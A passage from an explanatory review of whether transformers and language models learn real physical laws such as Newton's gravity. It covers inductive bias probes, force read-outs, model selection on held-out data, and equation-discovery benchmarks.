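They also checked that the search could find the right formula. They gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law from the program's answers in all five samples. However, this program is an interpolator that just averages the answers of the two most similar stored examples, like the learner that averages neighbouring cells in the addition table. Recovering the formula therefore shows that a model's answers follow the law, but not that the model uses the law to compute them.

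Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network doesn't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search will return some formula for any set of numbers, so if the network's answers are just inaccurate, different samples can easily produce different formulas.

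### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*, that does not depend on forces. It is based on the *state*, which is all the information required to determine what happens next under a postulated law. For a planet, the state is its position and velocity relative to the star and the masses of both. A model that has learned the law should rely on the state when it learns something new about orbits, even from a few examples.

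The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a row of squares. The counter starts on square 1, each input is a list of moves (right, left or stay), and the state is the square where the counter ends up. The tester randomly assigns each square an output of 0 or 1, then labels a small set of inputs with the outputs of their final squares. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on this dataset, records the copy's answers for other inputs, and repeats the process with many new datasets.

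The tester compares the model's answers for pairs of inputs. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the model's answer for input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the state. One measure is how often the model gives the same answer for two inputs in the same state:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

The other is how often it gives different answers for two inputs in different states:

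$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

The inputs "right" and "right, stay" end on square 2, and "right, right" and "right, right, stay" end on square 3. The table shows the answers that three learners might give for these four inputs, in that order, after training on four datasets.

| Outputs for squares 2 and 3 | Uses the final square | Uses the last move | Gives every input the same answer |
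|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The learner that uses the final square always treats inputs from the same square alike. Its D-IB is only 0.5 because two squares get the same random output half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores to make a perfect score 1. The learner that uses the last move can still fit a small dataset if, for example, all the inputs for square 2 end in "right" and all those for square 3 end in "stay". But it then treats other inputs from the same square differently. The third learner ignores its input and still gets a perfect R-IB, so the probe needs both measures.

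With five squares, a transformer trained to predict the next move always predicted a legal one. Its rescaled scores on the probe were only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB.

For orbits, the probe measures how similar the answers are, since two planets almost never have exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared its answers for pairs of new inputs:

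$$\hat{I}(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

This quantity is 0 if the two answers are the same after every dataset, and more negative the more they differ. The researchers also calculated it for an *oracle*, a simple model that learns from the same examples but receives the true state as input. The oracle has less information than an informed observer, because it still has to learn each weighted sum from 100 examples.

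The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. If it had extrapolated from the state, it would have treated two inputs as similar whenever the oracle did. The network still did poorly in another version, in which the two bodies had similar masses and it received two correct outputs from every test orbit.

A poor result on the probe does not show what the network uses instead of the state. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this for the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of the pieces. Networks trained to predict moves tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. A network needs only the set of legal moves to predict a legal move,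 just as it needs only a planet's ellipse to predict the planet's position.

A network can also do poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful. The Othello transformer had about the same R-IB as an untrained network and a lower D-IB. But after both were fine-tuned to judge whether black or white had more pieces, the Othello transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained network 75.4%.

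### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input showed which symbols stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the network's internal codes for these symbols, the best linear fit explained only about 86% of the coordinates' variation. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, and therefore can't calculate forces. But this network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had precise information about them, perhaps in a form that a linear fit misses.

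Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much better at recovering from these errors.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's theory needs only two. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

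$$\vec{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec{r}_{\text{now}} - \vec{r}_{\text{before}} + \vec{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star. Here $\vec{a}$ is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to calculate something like $\vec{a}$.

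| | Sees 2 past positions | Sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the force that a linear reading explains | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Variation in the ellipse's shape and direction that it explains | about 90% | 99.8% |
| Forecasts | less accurate | more accurate |

The network that saw 100 positions had a more precise internal description of the ellipse and made better forecasts. A developer who chose between the two networks by held-out error would therefore pick the one that uses Kepler's approach over the one that uses Newton's.

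Whether the other network discovered Newton's law depends on how much its designers built into it. Liu and colleagues consider the limit of two positions a minimal assumption. The network still has to learn a lot, including that gravity points towards the star and weakens with the square of the distance. Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but they gave their network considerably more help by building in Newton's laws of motion.

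But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's theory requires two. Someone who did not know the theory would probably have given the network more positions, because that improved its forecasts. They would also have had no reason to look for forces inside the network.

Limiting the network to two positions works only because every star in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In their units, gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 in one time step. Around a star twice as heavy, the shift would be about 0.08. A network can't infer the star's mass from two positions, so it could not accurately predict Vafa and colleagues' orbits, where the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. It would need at least a third position to measure how sharply the path bends.

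Liu and colleagues also ran a different test from Vafa and colleagues. They showed that one can read the force from inside their network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use Newton's law to learn a new task. Liu and colleagues did not report that second test. Their result is good evidence that a transformer can learn to represent forces if someone restricts its input in the right way, but little evidence that it would find the law without that help.

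### Neural activity that fits the wrong dynamics

Scientists who don't already know the law usually choose the model that best predicts held-out data. In a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mikhail Genkin and Tatiana Engel compared models of neural activity and found that choosing this way can lead to the wrong model. According to Michalowski's summary in *How to figure out what you don't know*, models that predicted well did not necessarily represent the real network well, and the best models were the most consistent across datasets.

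*Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (Genkin, Hughes and Engel, 2021) explains how the method works and extends it to decisions. It describes the brain's activity during a decision as a ball rolling over a landscape while being pushed at random. Researchers can't see the ball and only record electrical spikes from neurons, which become more or less frequent as the ball moves. The landscape corresponds to the law. Activity drifts steadily towards a decision if the landscape is an even slope, and jumps if it has barriers.

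The fitting program starts with a flat landscape and gradually adds features, which tend to be real at first and noise later. Genkin and colleagues report that stopping when predictions on held-out data are most accurate does not reliably separate real features from false ones in such flexible models. One likely reason is that a false bump hardly affects the predictions if the ball seldom reaches it.

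They instead split the recordings into two halves and fit landscapes of varying complexity to each. They then compare landscapes of equal complexity and keep the most complex pair that still agrees closely. Real features should appear in both halves, while noise should differ between them. In simulations with a known true landscape, the pair they selected matched it well.

Agreement between the two halves of the data doesn't rule out an error that both share. In one simulation, each recording ended when the ball reached the edge of the landscape. When the researchers left this ending out of their model, the program added a false barrier near one edge, and the landscape with the barrier fitted the data better than the true one. Both halves of the recordings end the same way, so both would probably produce the barrier. Similarly, two separate collections of planetary orbits would agree on Kepler's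 ellipses.

### Marking the equation as well as the forecast

If a test requires the model to submit an equation, the tester can mark the equation separately from the model's predictions. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model chooses where to place test particles, observes how they move, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes if the program's error on held-out particles is below 10% of the variation in their paths and the explanation earns at least 90% of the marks.

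The best of 11 models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. The most accurate predictions and the best explanations came from different models. Another language model graded the explanations using criteria written by people, so some of this mismatch could come from the grading.

Other tests compare the submitted equation with the true one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses one such test, NewtonBench, which contains 324 tasks based on altered laws of physics. One score records whether the submitted equation has the right form, regardless of its constants, and the other measures the error of its predictions on 5,000 inputs.

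A model can do well on either of these two kinds of score and badly on the other. *FoundPDE* (2026) describes a model that recovers equations for how quantities change across space and time. For one family of wave equations, it found 99.5% of the correct terms, but the average error of its solutions was about 30%. For another family, it found only 79.0% of the terms, yet the average error was below 1.2%. An equation with the right terms can still give poor forecasts if its constants are slightly wrong, because errors can build up over time. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) therefore measures long forecasts as well as single steps.

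In *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026) give an extreme example of a wrong equation that forecasts well. They gave a program data from a simple model of the atmosphere and a list of terms from which to build its equations, but left every correct term off the list. On two of five recordings in which the atmosphere repeated a small cycle, the program's equations still predicted held-out data perfectly. Equations built from this list scored at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 for correct terms and constants.

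The correct equation isn't proof of discovery either, because a language model may remember it. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 well-known physics equations, which the paper interprets as a sign of recall. It recommends hiding the names of the variables. LLM-SRBench, as *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, rearranges known equations to give a different quantity. Newton's law, for example, could become a formula for the distance:

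$$r = \sqrt{\frac{G m_1 m_2}{F}}$$

A model that remembers the law could do this rearrangement itself, so the benchmark also includes equations that combine known terms with invented ones.

Real scientific data may have no known equation to compare a model's formula with. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) asks language models for formulas that explain held-out observations better than published ones and respect physical constraints. The models often produced better formulas than the ones they chose, so a poor final answer can come from misjudging the candidates.

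Sometimes the data can't show which law is right. Gallo and colleagues mention a planet on a circular orbit, whose motion fits both gravity and a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches. If both pull with a strength of 1 at distance 1, they produce the same circle. At distance 2, gravity would pull with a strength of 0.25 and the spring with a strength of 2, but the planet never goes there. More observations of the same orbit would not distinguish the two laws, but observations of an elliptical orbit would, because the planet's distance changes along it.

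In this case, the data do not justify returning either law with confidence. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) includes systems whose equations the available data cannot determine and counts how often a method correctly marks them as ambiguous instead of returning a single wrong equation.
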